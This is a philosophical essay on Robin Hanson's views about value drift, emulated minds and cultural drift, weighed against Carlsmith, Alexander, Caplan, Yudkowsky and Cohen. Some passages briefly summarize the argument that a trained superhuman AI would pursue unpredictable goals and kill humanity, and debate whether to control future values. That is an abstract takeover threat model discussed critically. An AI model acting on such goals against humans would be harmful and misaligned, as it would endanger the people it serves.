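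In *On Value Drift* (2018), Hanson described the historical change in values as looking like a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps lead ten times as far. A random walk in one or two dimensions keeps returning to where it began, but in three or more it eventually leaves for good, and values surely vary in more than three ways. Hanson concluded that there is no obvious limit to how far they can go. Someone who cares much less about other people's values the further these are from their own should therefore expect the distant future to go very wrong. But if biology limits how far values can move, the distance stops growing once they reach that limit.

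In the em era, human nature would mostly limit how far values could change, because ems are emulations of human brains. Their culture could still take their values far from ours. Once somebody understood minds well enough to redesign them, whatever came after the ems might not have these limits.

### Would values keep changing without new kinds of mind?

Hanson thinks that most fear of new kinds of mind is fear of the future in general. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly follow technical and economic change, and that past trends suggest economic change will become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. If all three are true, our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody ever builds an AI.

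The third premise is the weakest. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so a fiftyfold acceleration would make it double in under four months. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson attributes such speed to copied minds, and it is hard to see what else could produce it. Without the acceleration, values would still change, but over many centuries.

Even slow change would eventually give our descendants very different values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept a change of 1% in each generation, even though it adds up to a very different future. If each generation lost 1% of the values it inherited and no later generation recovered them, about 37% of today's values would remain after a hundred generations. Less than 1% would remain after five hundred generations, the length of a 10,000-year reflection.

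Selection can also be quick without new technology. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson pointed to groups that grow much faster than the societies around them, such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect with large families. If a group starts as one person in a thousand and grows by half in each generation while everyone else's numbers stay level, it equals the rest after seventeen generations, or about 340 years. This result depends on children keeping their parents' values. If a third of each new generation leaves for the mainstream, the group stops growing.

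Hanson applied the same reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI would kill everybody. As he paraphrases them in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they argue that knowing how a mind was shaped helps little in predicting what it will want in new conditions. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or want sex with contraception, so nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. Most things it might want would lead it to kill us. They add that minds that feel joy or contain anything of value are rare among possible minds, so the AI would probably not be one of them.

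Hanson replies that the argument would apply to any descendants, since they will also have changed through selection or training. If we divide them into a small "us" and a big "them", the same argument implies that the big group will want unpredictable things and kill the small one. Anyone who accepts it should therefore prevent all changed descendants from existing, including human ones. Hanson also rejects three of the argument's assumptions. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that past training does tell us something about later wants, and that people need not exert all their influence at the start, since they might spend a long time rewarding good behaviour and correcting bad.

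Falk Lieder, who read a reposted copy, agreed with Hanson that past training helps predict later values. Lieder argued that ice cream sets off a detector that evolved to find energy-rich food, and that we should expect any mind with limited powers to have detectors that new things can fool. Erich Grunewald answered that this explains ice cream but hardly explains monasteries, chess or the peacock's tail. Grunewald seems right that the details are unpredictable, but Hanson's second objection requires only that past training is some guide. It plainly is for humans, most of whom still love their children.

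The review is less convincing as an argument for treating AI and human descendants alike. Yudkowsky and Soares predict an "alien mechanical mind" almost entirely unlike anything that humans evolved and then developed through culture. That claim about AI doesn't apply to a great-grandchild with the same kind of brain as ours. Hanson anticipated this reply and sees much less difference between the two, because culture makes humans so pliable. He suspects that his opponents think culture matters little compared with DNA. The comparison with descendants is strongest for ems, which have human brains, and anyone who fears ems for being alien should explain why they don't fear their own grandchildren.

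Other readers told him that AI is different because it might change faster. Hanson answered that he doesn't see why clock time should matter, compared with how much the main actors experience. That answer works for the ems, who would live through the change one day at a time, but speed matters a great deal to ordinary humans, who would see it all happen almost at once. Hanson had written in 2023 that if values change fast enough, we will overlap with descendants who are in conflict with us and more powerful. He hoped that older minds might retire to the margins and live on their investments, but admitted that this is "far from assured".

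### The risk our ancestors took

Grace asked Hanson whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what we care about. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson replied that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. Our ancestors took the same risk by letting us exist. Parents raise children to be like themselves but also let them decide some things, and Hanson would give later generations the same freedom.

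Hanson has trouble maintaining that controlling how values change is "not feasible". Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could hold chosen values in place almost indefinitely. Hanson doubts this, and thinks that any creature whose values could never change would be too impoverished to grow into anything interesting. But he also fears that humanity will coordinate to stop change forever, which is a form of control. In *This is the Dream Time* he went further and imagined that a few choices in our era might permanently change the options open to everyone later. He can reconcile these views by saying that people could stop change but could not steer it precisely. Then only precise steering would be "not feasible", but a long reflection would need it to end successfully.

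Hanson's argument about fairness is biological as well as moral. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), his essay for the magazine Quillette, defines a person's "genes" broadly as whatever shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Minds that learn law, friendship, music and democracy from us are therefore our descendants, whatever they run on, and natural selection does not favour creatures that put their own generation ahead of their descendants. He compares restricting new minds to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the people of space eventually outnumber the people of Earth. Before anyone leaves, everyone who could become an ancestor of the space people lives on Earth, and the ban helps none of them.

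Natural selection is a poor guide to what is good, however. It produced very well-adapted wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Preferring your own generation to strange descendants may be an "evolutionary mistake", as Hanson says, but so is using contraception, which most people don't regret. Even if we can't prevent the change, it may still be bad, and there is no need to persuade anyone to permit it.

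In a more careful version of the argument, Hanson told Mowshowitz that it is hard to know what one wants, and that a theory which predicts an attachment gives some reason to endorse it. Selection predicts attachment to family and lineage, and people do feel it. It does not predict that people will favor their own generation over all later ones, so Hanson suggests we should hold that preference more loosely. This avoids the error of calling whatever evolved good. But Hanson also says that selection predicts the behavior of modern people less well than that of people in any other era, so its predictions should be a weak guide to what modern people want.

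Hanson invites us to be glad that the ancient Greeks did not make the future keep their values. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, replies in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) that nearly anyone who comes to exist is glad that nobody arranged for someone with different values to exist instead. If we carelessly created a civilisation that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad too. He thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad once they had understood and reflected. If somebody could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own lights.

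Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he holds that reason had little to do with how values changed. This suggests that the Greeks might still be horrified by our world however long they reflected. If we are in the Greeks' position, our descendants' world may horrify us even once we fully understand it. Carlsmith asks why that should be good. He says that if change would leave the future worthless by our standards, those who care about its value should exert more control over it.

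Carlsmith grants Hanson's history only for the sake of argument, and suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks or the foragers would be on reflection. He also denies that influencing future values amounts to brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. That person hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people, and he credits Hanson with noticing something important about this. He wants any control to leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection.

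This reply succeeds against the appeal to gratitude, and it shows that we need some further reason to welcome change on the scale Hanson describes. But the call for more control is justified only if the future would otherwise be worthless by our lights, not merely strange, and if control would work without unacceptable drawbacks. Hanson disputes both. When Mowshowitz pressed him on what sort of future would make him wish humanity had never built AI, he found the judgement very hard. He said that a vast uniform universe would disappoint him, and that he hopes for complexity. Descendants with unfamiliar values could provide plenty of complexity.

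### What control might cost

Hanson accepts that our descendants will be weird because he thinks the alternative is a civilisation that stays in the solar system and slowly decays. According to Lantz, he told Grace he fears that people will not want to go to the many strange places technology could take humanity, and will coordinate around the world to prevent it. He sees nuclear energy as an early case. He calls a civilisation that never expands into the universe "quiet" and prefers a "loud" one, which would fill the nearest million galaxies and eventually meet others like itself. He thinks the choice comes when people can first send colonists to another star, because after that nobody can coordinate the whole of civilisation again.

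*Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* explains why Hanson thinks the danger is close. Most people have always feared change, and he believes they would have voted against most of it if they had clearly seen it coming. Now that language models have given everyone a vivid glimpse of a strange future, the world may vote to stop this change, then the next one, "until progress grinds to a halt".

The long reflection would block more change than a glimpse of the future would, because everyone would spend centuries examining where each choice leads, with the power to refuse it. If Hanson is right about how people react to what they see, they would refuse nearly everything. But someone who thinks informed consent matters could object that, on Hanson's account, progress has depended on people not knowing what they were getting. He then needs some reason to think the results were good other than that the people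 who resulted are pleased with them. Hanson writes only that if long-term change has been good on net, ignorance deserves some of the credit. Deciding whether past value change was progress requires choosing a standard to judge it by.

Advocates of reflection propose delay, which the choice between a quiet civilisation and a loud one leaves out. When Grace raised this option, Hanson doubted that waiting would make much difference in the long run, because people can learn about many things only by doing them. He argued that if people in 1960 had thought about computers for twenty years before building more, to make sure they got only the kinds they wanted, they would probably have learned very little.

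This is a better argument against the long reflection than the threat of decay, because it applies even to a reflection that ends on time. It challenges the assumption that reflection would improve the choice. Still, mistakes with computers did little harm, and engineers could throw away a bad design and try another, whereas nobody could recall a bad set of values once its holders had reached a million galaxies. The example supports trying things on a small scale first, and a reflection could allow such trials if it restricted only irreversible actions.

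In the conversations, Hanson also gives little reason to think that a quiet civilisation would decay. The Sun will keep shining for a very long time, and a careful society might stay as it was. He later found a reason, which complicated his position.

### Cultural drift

By 2024, Hanson had begun to argue that the values of the modern world are changing badly. His dated list, *My Culture Posts*, contains two posts from 2018, none after that until October 2023, and over forty from 2024. He calls the problem "cultural drift", meaning change in shared norms that selection is too weak to correct. The term is narrower than value drift because it excludes change that spreads by selection.

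*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a talk Hanson gave in 2024. Evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within a species, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. A whole community shares its norms about marriage or work, so selection can act on those norms only if communities with different ones do better or worse. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of distinct cultures has fallen sharply, and war and famine destroy fewer of those that remain. These cultures keep changing internally, but little happens to them when the changes are bad. Hanson told his audience that he was scared.

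Having several independent cultures makes it less likely that all of them will fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any century a culture has a 30% chance of adopting norms that would eventually ruin it. With one world culture, the chance of general ruin is 30%. With five independent cultures, the chance that all adopt such norms is about 0.24%, and with ten it is about 0.0006%. The survivors can then spread, or others can copy them. This benefit disappears if cultures copy one another before it is clear which norms are ruinous, and Hanson thinks they do. In *Old Folks See Culture Change* (2024), he observes that individuals are wary of letting other people change their values, while communities take up the values of prestigious associates "with abandon".

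*Fear Change* considers whether competition between activists could replace competition between cultures. Activists promote rival values for everyone to adopt. Hanson finds it hard to see why the winning values would be the ones that help a culture survive in the long run, since they win by appealing to people now. He allows that past evolution might have given cultures some mechanism that tracks long-term success, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims this.

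Hanson's ideas go back to *This is the Dream Time*, where he argued that our distant ancestors and our distant descendants will have more in common with each other than with us. Both live in scattered, slow-changing societies near subsistence, where people suffer for false beliefs and harmful habits. We live in a brief period of growth, rich enough to survive our mistakes, and he called it the most "consequentially deluded and unadaptive" era ever. The growth can't last, because an income that doubled every century would be about 10^3000 times larger in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. When growth stops, he expects the groups that have the most children to grow faster than the economy, unless some central power prevents it. A commenter on the essay thought such a power quite likely, since whoever is in charge will restrict breeding wherever it causes them trouble.

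*The Age of Em* adopted this picture. Its introduction predicts that our descendants will eventually "awake from our dreamtime", which sounded fairly gentle. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson wrote that in 2009 he had not noticed that change inside cultures was speeding up, or thought about how painful a return to strong selection might be. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a reply by another writer, quotes him as saying that he now sees his own culture as broken and feels betrayed by it. The Trajectory's interview episode *Robin Hanson* presents his warning that, unless the present world order radically changes course, it will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will replace it.

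Hanson's diagnosis is uncertain. The number of cultures has clearly fallen, and low birth rates in rich countries are the sort of maladaptation he has in mind. But it is hard to tell whether a recent norm is harmful or a useful response to new conditions, and small families may be either. Under Hanson's theory, only the long-run fate of whole cultures can settle the question, so he has little evidence to test the theory with before the collapse he predicts.

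### Does he want values to change freely?

Hanson told Grace in 2023 that descendants should choose what they become. A year later he was alarmed that people in rich, free societies had chosen to have fewer children and follow their activists. No law made them do either, so they changed freely in the ordinary sense, but he thinks the change is leading to disaster.

The two positions fit together if "free" means free of central control and open to selection. Hanson trusts change when many groups try different values and suffer for their mistakes, but not when one connected world changes together and nothing corrects it. Individual choice matters little in either case. Under strong selection, people can choose any values they like, but those who choose badly leave few successors, so the values that last are mostly the ones that help their holders multiply. Hanson's plea to let descendants choose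 therefore sounds liberal in a way that his theory of change doesn't support.

The distinction strengthens his objection to an endless reflection. A world government would keep all of humanity under one set of rules, with no rivals or wars, and would forbid groups to break away and try something else. He expects norms to go bad under these conditions. Such a world might not even stay static, because its people could keep changing their minds about family, authority or the purpose of the reflection while nothing selected among the changes. This gives a reason to expect decay, which the conversations of 2023 lacked. It also gives him an argument against shorter reflections, since a few centuries have been enough to produce the drift he complains of now.

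Hanson is now less opposed to control than he was. In 2026 he warned in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation". Looking for such ways means looking for a means of steering. He would steer the process by which values compete and leave the outcome open, while Carlsmith would also rule out some outcomes. They therefore disagree less than the argument over the Greeks suggests. Variety and competition also appeal to people who don't particularly favour ems. *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* (2025) credits competition between groups with the rise of large-scale cooperation, and recommends a society that is open to both variation and competition and avoids locking in values too early.

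In 2021, before he developed this theory, Hanson preferred the unconstrained em era to an endless reflection. The theory supports that preference only if the em era has selection among whole cultures. The em economy would select workers and firms more intensely than almost any other imaginable world, but that is selection within a culture. In his forecast, ems crowd into a few enormous cities and trade in one fast economy, so they could be very well selected for their jobs and still share norms that no rival culture ever tests. This possibility had occurred to him by July 2024, when he published a post titled *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. By his own theory, he should prefer an em era with many separate cultures to one with a single culture, even if neither had any regulation.

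## Which future is better by the values people hold now?

In his theory of cultural drift, Hanson judges values by whether they help a society last. Most people would instead judge a future by how well it provides what they already care about, such as family, health, free time, liberty and interesting work. These count as present values whether or not people would still hold them after thinking for longer. People weigh them differently, so we can't use them to give each future a single score, but we can use them to identify what each would lack.

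### What each future would keep and lose

The most obvious loss in the em era is free time. In *Book Review* (2016), his review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how an employer might get around workers' need for it. One em takes a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts work in good spirits. But for each day the original spends on holiday, her copies spend a thousand days working.

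Ems could retire, but in a way that few people would now choose. Suppose a year of computing at full speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. If she slows down a thousandfold, she needs ten cents a year, which her savings earn at 1% interest. She would experience about one week for every twenty years that passed, while everything around her changed beyond recognition.

Ems would have no biological bodies, and their population could grow by copying, without anyone raising children. Hanson thinks ems might also suppress their own sexuality, because competition would push them to spend that time and attention on work. There would also be fewer kinds of people. If a trillion ems came from a thousand originals, each original would have a billion copies on average. Alexander imagines Elon Musk going to a bar where the bartender and his drinking companion are also Elon Musk. Copies would grow apart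 as they lived different lives, but they would start from the same few personalities.

Hanson expects most ems not to see deletion as death. Alexander points out that whether they are right will hardly affect the outcome, because ems who hold this view will volunteer for work that ends in deletion, and the economy will leave the others behind. But it matters a good deal by present values, since many people today would count deleting somebody with her own day of memories as a death. If employers select ems for being calm about deletion, the ems' calm is poor evidence that deletion does them no harm.

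Much of what people value would survive. Ems would have friends, colleagues, marriages and reputations, and superb entertainment in whatever leisure time they could get. They could also be free of hunger, pain and illness. Hanson adds, in a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's 2016 critique on Econlib, that most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and that being poor would hurt their pride less than it hurts people's now, because nearly everyone else would be poor too.

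Caplan asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, so it can't be a very useful way to motivate people. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear motivated them very well. Hanson doesn't expect much slavery among ems, because he thinks free workers produce more and cost little when wages are near subsistence. Still, a painless em era depends on ems being able to leave a bad employer, and an unconstrained era might have no rules to guarantee this.

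Ordinary humans would keep nearly everything on the list. They would have bodies, children and leisure, and their savings could grow with the em economy. Caplan thinks they would have a great life under Hanson's forecast, but he doubts that it would last. Many generations of ems would pass in each human year, and he estimates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the yearly risk would be around 40%. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At the typical em speed, a calendar year contains a thousand em years, or fifty twenty-year generations, which gives a risk of about 22%. The risk would reach 40% after two years, as long as Hanson expects the whole era to last. Hanson hopes ems would leave human property alone because their own retirees would rely on the same laws.

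The ranking therefore depends partly on whom people think of as their descendants. Hanson means the ems, while Caplan says that he and almost everyone else mean biological humans. Someone who cares only about biological humans might find the em era attractive, though rather dangerous.

An endless reflection would give people most of what the ems lack. They would keep their bodies, raise children, have time to themselves and live among billions of different people, and nobody could copy or delete them. They could fall in love, write novels and argue with their neighbours. They would be safe from extinction, and they could be comfortable if the world was already rich when it stopped changing.

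People in a long reflection would have little novelty or liberty, however, because the rules would forbid settling the stars and any invention or way of life that risked irreversible change. Many people also want their grandchildren to be free to choose how to live, and an endless reflection would deny those grandchildren many of the biggest choices.

Judging by their present values, most people would probably find the endless reflection better if they compared the lives of typical residents. It keeps the things most people now build their lives around, while the em era keeps work and friendship but gives up much of the rest. Someone who puts liberty or discovery first could reasonably disagree, though an em who must work twelve hours a day to pay for her hardware isn't very free either.

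### Alexander and Hanson on what ems would lose

Hanson expected readers of his book to recoil from the em era. He grants that those who want to prevent it may be right that preventing it would keep them true to their core values. But he advises them first to look at the era as its typical residents would, and to learn what those residents enjoy, what they are proud of, and what they would criticise about our time.

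Alexander accepts that ems would probably be happy and that utilitarians would find it hard to object to them. He objects to a common habit of thought. People notice that their ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism, decide that they themselves are wiser, and approve in advance of whatever values the future brings. Alexander recalls a science-fiction story set in a fairly ordinary future, except that rape was legal and people saw opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining this. He concludes that people who claim to accept any future values are thinking only of values slightly more progressive than their own.

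Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a future that would upset even these people, but isn't sure he should also praise Hanson for not being upset by it. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, but readers still recognise it as a dystopia because people want more than material security. Alexander admits that his own values are "provincial and arbitrary", but asks whether he may defend them anyway, whatever it takes, because they are his.

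Alexander fears something worse than overwork, an economy that is "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". He calls it the "Ascended Economy" and takes the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. For example, a company might make batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and one of its batteries eventually helps a mother drive her child to football practice. To make more profit, the company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend in order to grow replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other factories instead of into cars. When every company has done the same, the economy can still build mines and perhaps even conquer other planets, but nobody is left for it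 to serve.

Alexander thinks an em economy is already part of the way there, and that adjustments to em minds would take it further. Hanson assumes that engineers can make only limited adjustments, but Alexander thinks these would be enough. A drug affects the whole brain and body, whereas a software change could act on one small region of an em's brain, and an em has no body to harm. Researchers could also run trials on thousands of copies of one em and reload any that died.

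One adjustment might work like a stimulant, with a higher dose for an em distracted by philosophy. Another would act on the brain's reward centre, which produces pleasure. Ems who controlled this second adjustment themselves could be content without leisure, but Alexander thinks they would be more abject than slaves if their employers controlled it. Employers could copy the 1% of people who didn't mind this, so they wouldn't have to persuade the rest.

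By the end of the review he is less troubled by this future. He could regard the Ascended Economy as morally neutral if it contained no conscious thought, or only minds in permanent bliss, while ordinary humans lived on their investments in enclaves. He even thinks this would be much better than anyone has a right to expect. His objection therefore applies most strongly to the stages before it, when ems are still conscious but have lost most of what makes their lives recognisably human.

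Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016). He was pleased that Alexander accepted nearly all of his account of what would happen if cheap ems came next. Hanson claimed less expertise on whether the result would be good, but he thought Alexander cared too much about leisure. In his view, Alexander had the values of a forager and could not see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or morally important. Hanson found this ironic because Alexander wrote long, careful essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and Hanson thought many copies of him, pretty much as he was, would be in demand in an em economy.

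Hanson also argued that the traits Alexander expected employers to remove are useful. They evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form relationships, which matter in any office. Hanson offered no assurances about the long term and thought it reasonable to worry about what we would lose. But he was convinced that we would see some value in workaholic ems, because most of the people we admire are workaholics.

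This misses part of the objection. Alexander's worst case was a worker who could think only about her task and whose employer controlled what she enjoyed, whereas Alexander can stop writing whenever he likes. We also admire workaholics partly for what they do for other people, but in the Ascended Economy the work no longer benefits anyone.

Hanson's argument about usefulness is better, but usefulness protects less than it seems to. According to his book, mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by 1% a minute, so breaks should take up roughly a tenth of the working day. An em economy would therefore keep breaks, but only until somebody found an adjustment that removed fatigue. A commenter on his post explained why people would look for one. A modified em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry, and its designers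 could collect 5% of the industry's wages until somebody did better. Twenty such improvements in a row would cut the cost of an em by nearly 90%. Hanson claimed only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the *early* em era, which might last only a few months because ems run so fast.

Hanson said in the 2021 forum thread that the em era probably holds more of what he values than today's world does. "More" could mean a larger total or a better life for each person. Eight billion people with five free hours a day have 40 billion free hours between them, while a trillion ems with half an hour each, in a day as they experience it, have 500 billion. Hanson could therefore be right about the total even if almost everyone today would hate to change places with an em. Because he was comparing the em era with the present, his remark supports his preference for ems over an endless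 reflection only if the reflection would not be much better than the present. Someone who worries a lot about extinction might think it would be.

### How much does the loss of one value matter?

Yudkowsky defended "provincial" human values seven years before Alexander did, and made a stronger claim. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings who looked nothing like us and had pleasures we could not imagine, but he thought we would get this only if our descendants inherited the values that make us find such a galaxy wonderful.

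Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes only one component of human values. A mind with no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings but didn't care whether they were about anything real might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that didn't value consciousness might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. He thinks any of these losses would destroy almost all value, though he does not say this about every possible loss.

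A simple model makes Yudkowsky's claim easier to judge. Suppose a good future has ten components, each with a score of 1. If its value is the sum of the scores, losing one component leaves 90% of the value. If its value is the product, losing one leaves nothing, and a fall to 0.9 in every component leaves about 35%. The claim requires at least some components to multiply. Consciousness probably does, because a life without experience seems worth nothing to the one who lives it. A world without jokes would be sadder but still worth living in, so humour probably doesn't multiply.

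He expects readers to object that any successful mind would evolve boredom, since a creature that never tries anything new will lose to one that does. He replies that an efficient mind would explore only as much as it needed to, then keep using the best option it had found. Human boredom makes us want novelty for its own sake, and he sees it as an accident of our evolution.

Ems would start with the full inheritance Yudkowsky asks for, because they are copies of human brains. An em era in which nobody altered minds much would therefore be far from worthless by his standard, even if life in it was hard. The adjustments Alexander fears would damage exactly the parts of the inheritance that Yudkowsky names. An em whose employer controlled her reward centre could feel that she had made a great discovery when she had only drafted a contract.

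An endless reflection would keep the inheritance but offer little novelty. Over a million years, fifty thousand generations might live in much the same way. But each person would still find love, work and old age new, and living varied lives that resemble earlier ones is very different from repeating a single experience. The repetition would matter most to people who value novelty across history as a whole, or who live long enough to see it.

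Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's claim in the comments on the essay, which LessWrong displays as *What is human morals and metamorals?*. He wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion", and asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that we judge evolution's path to be fortunate by using the values it gave us. This explains why the path looks lucky to us, but it doesn't answer Hanson's further question of whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. Ems would presumably be among the successors more likely to have good values, since they begin with human ones.

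Another commenter objected that humans also differ from one another, so even a future that preserved human morality might horrify many people living now. Carlsmith developed this objection at length in *An even deeper atheism*, the essay that follows his reply to Hanson about the Greeks.

Carlsmith first asks why a small difference in values should matter so much. If two people want nearly the same things, what pleases one will mostly please the other in familiar situations. But an extremely powerful agent would search through every possible arrangement of matter for the one that best satisfies its own values. In very unfamiliar arrangements, the two people's values may no longer agree, and the best arrangement by one person's values may be no better than a random one by the other's. Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison to train lines that share a route through San Francisco and then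 divide, so the choice of train matters only to someone travelling past the last shared station.

This argument applies to people as well as AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe full of repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine, and on Yudkowsky's view, acting on their values would destroy nearly everything of worth. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness share much with those who want to minimize suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Even a person's later self is a threat, since people's values shift a little when they read a book or fall in love. Taken to its end, the argument implies that each person can trust only their present self.

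Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many humans would do far better with such power than an AI that wanted only paperclips. People's values might also converge if they thought for long enough, but he calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended" hypothesis. He concludes from the argument that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with complete control. People now live alongside others whose values they don't share, partly because checks and balances prevent anyone from becoming a dictator. A balance of power isn't enough, since a world of competing AIs that wanted staples and drawing pins would still be worthless. Agents with good values also need enough power to protect those values.

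A reader of the essay pointed out that the argument against AI also implies that ordinary population growth is a disaster, since every new person has slightly different values and reduces everybody else's share of power. Hardly anyone thinks a world of 800 million people would be better for them than one of eight billion, so there is something wrong with the argument.

The extreme form of the fragility of value can't help to rank the two futures, because it implies that both are bad, and the present too. A weaker version is more useful. It holds that searching very hard for the best way to satisfy one narrow goal is dangerous, and firms in the em economy would search very hard for cheaper and more productive workers. An endless reflection would suppress most searches of this kind, but its single world government would leave no balance of power. In the em era, competition among many clans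 and firms makes it harder for one mistaken set of values to take over, though competition could still remove whatever isn't profitable.

### Would conserving what exists require a static world?

Yudkowsky wants to preserve kinds of value, such as novelty and consciousness, but someone might also want to preserve particular things. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher at Oxford, defended this attitude late in his life. In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), he describes the attitude as a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it.

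He gives three grounds for the bias. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, beyond the amount of value it contains. We can value it because of our own relationship to it. And we should accept some things as given, without trying to shape or control everything.

In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate the first ground with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could destroy the statue and use its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should leave *David* alone. For the second ground, they imagine a family that could put down its arthritic old dog, Jessie, and get a livelier puppy. Doing so would show that the family had never really valued Jessie.

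The bias has limits, which Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, expresses as a formula. Let *x* be the value of an existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets because it exists. Replacement is justified only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

If *x* is worth 100 and the extra weight is 20, the replacement must be worth more than 120. Even then, Cohen thinks we should regret what we lose. He never settled how large the extra weight should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers of an earlier version not to expect an answer on how far we should act on this truth when it conflicts with others.

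Cohen would probably have disliked the em era. He imagines a man who replaces defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones until much of him is artificial. Cohen calls this a "ghastly scenario", and the man has gone much of the way to becoming an em. Cohen would not even want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because he thinks they help make humans the particular creatures we cherish. That gives him a reason to reject the adjustments that Alexander fears, and perhaps some that Alexander would welcome.

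Cohen's bias is against replacing things people value, and much change only adds to them, so it doesn't follow that he should prefer an endless reflection. Michelangelo could carve *Eve* from another block, and people could settle an empty planet without destroying anything they cherish on Earth. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, notes that Cohen did not mean to defend the status quo in every case. Even an em era might replace less than it first appears, if ordinary humans kept their homes and families while ems built new cities elsewhere. But it would replace a great deal if ems took human property, as Caplan fears.

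A static world would also fail to conserve people, the particular things that matter most. Its institutions would last, but everyone in them would die and be replaced. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu observe that Cohen's reasoning gives some priority to extending the lives of existing people over replacing them with a new generation. An endless reflection that banned life extension would do the opposite. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, also starts from Cohen and argues that people may need to enhance themselves to keep their present balance of values. For example, a human who wanted to go on doing useful work among fast ems might need enhancement.

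Quigley thinks the bias comes mainly from people's attachment to the things that make up their lives, which makes losing those things painful. He thinks this attachment is worth keeping in moderation, because someone who is always looking for improvements may never be content with what they have. A good spouse doesn't keep looking for a slightly better partner, though nobody should put up with too many faults either. On this account, the reasons to conserve things weaken as people's attachments to them fade, so a change that takes several generations may do far less harm than the same change in two years. This is a strong objection to the speed of the em era for the ordinary humans who live through it, but a very weak reason to stop change forever.

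Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends a version of conservatism that doesn't depend on anyone's attachment. In Quigley's summary, some things matter for their own sake, and we have reason to preserve them if being preserved is good for them. People are the clearest case, and Nebel would include works of art and ecosystems. This could justify permanently protecting a forest or a cathedral, but a society could protect both and still change almost everything else.

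Bader raises a further difficulty with using Cohen's bias to rank whole futures. Once a replacement exists, the bias favours it too. A conservative today has a reason to resist replacing human society with em society, but a conservative in the em era would have a similar reason to protect the ems against anyone who wanted the old world back. Bader also asks whether we should have a matching bias towards destroying existing things that are bad. Cohen did not say, and the question matters here because a world that stopped changing now would preserve its prisons and slums along with its cathedrals.

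Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu conclude that Cohen's view limits how we may change human beings but doesn't forbid changing them. In a later paper, *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement*, they argue that opponents of enhancement also need to show that we may reasonably be partial to humanity. Such partiality would count against the em era only if ems weren't part of humanity, but ems remember human childhoods and think with copies of human brains. Cohen's bias is a reason to introduce ems slowly and to protect the people, places and ways of life that already exist. It therefore favours a constrained em era over an unconstrained one, but gives little support to a reflection that never ends.

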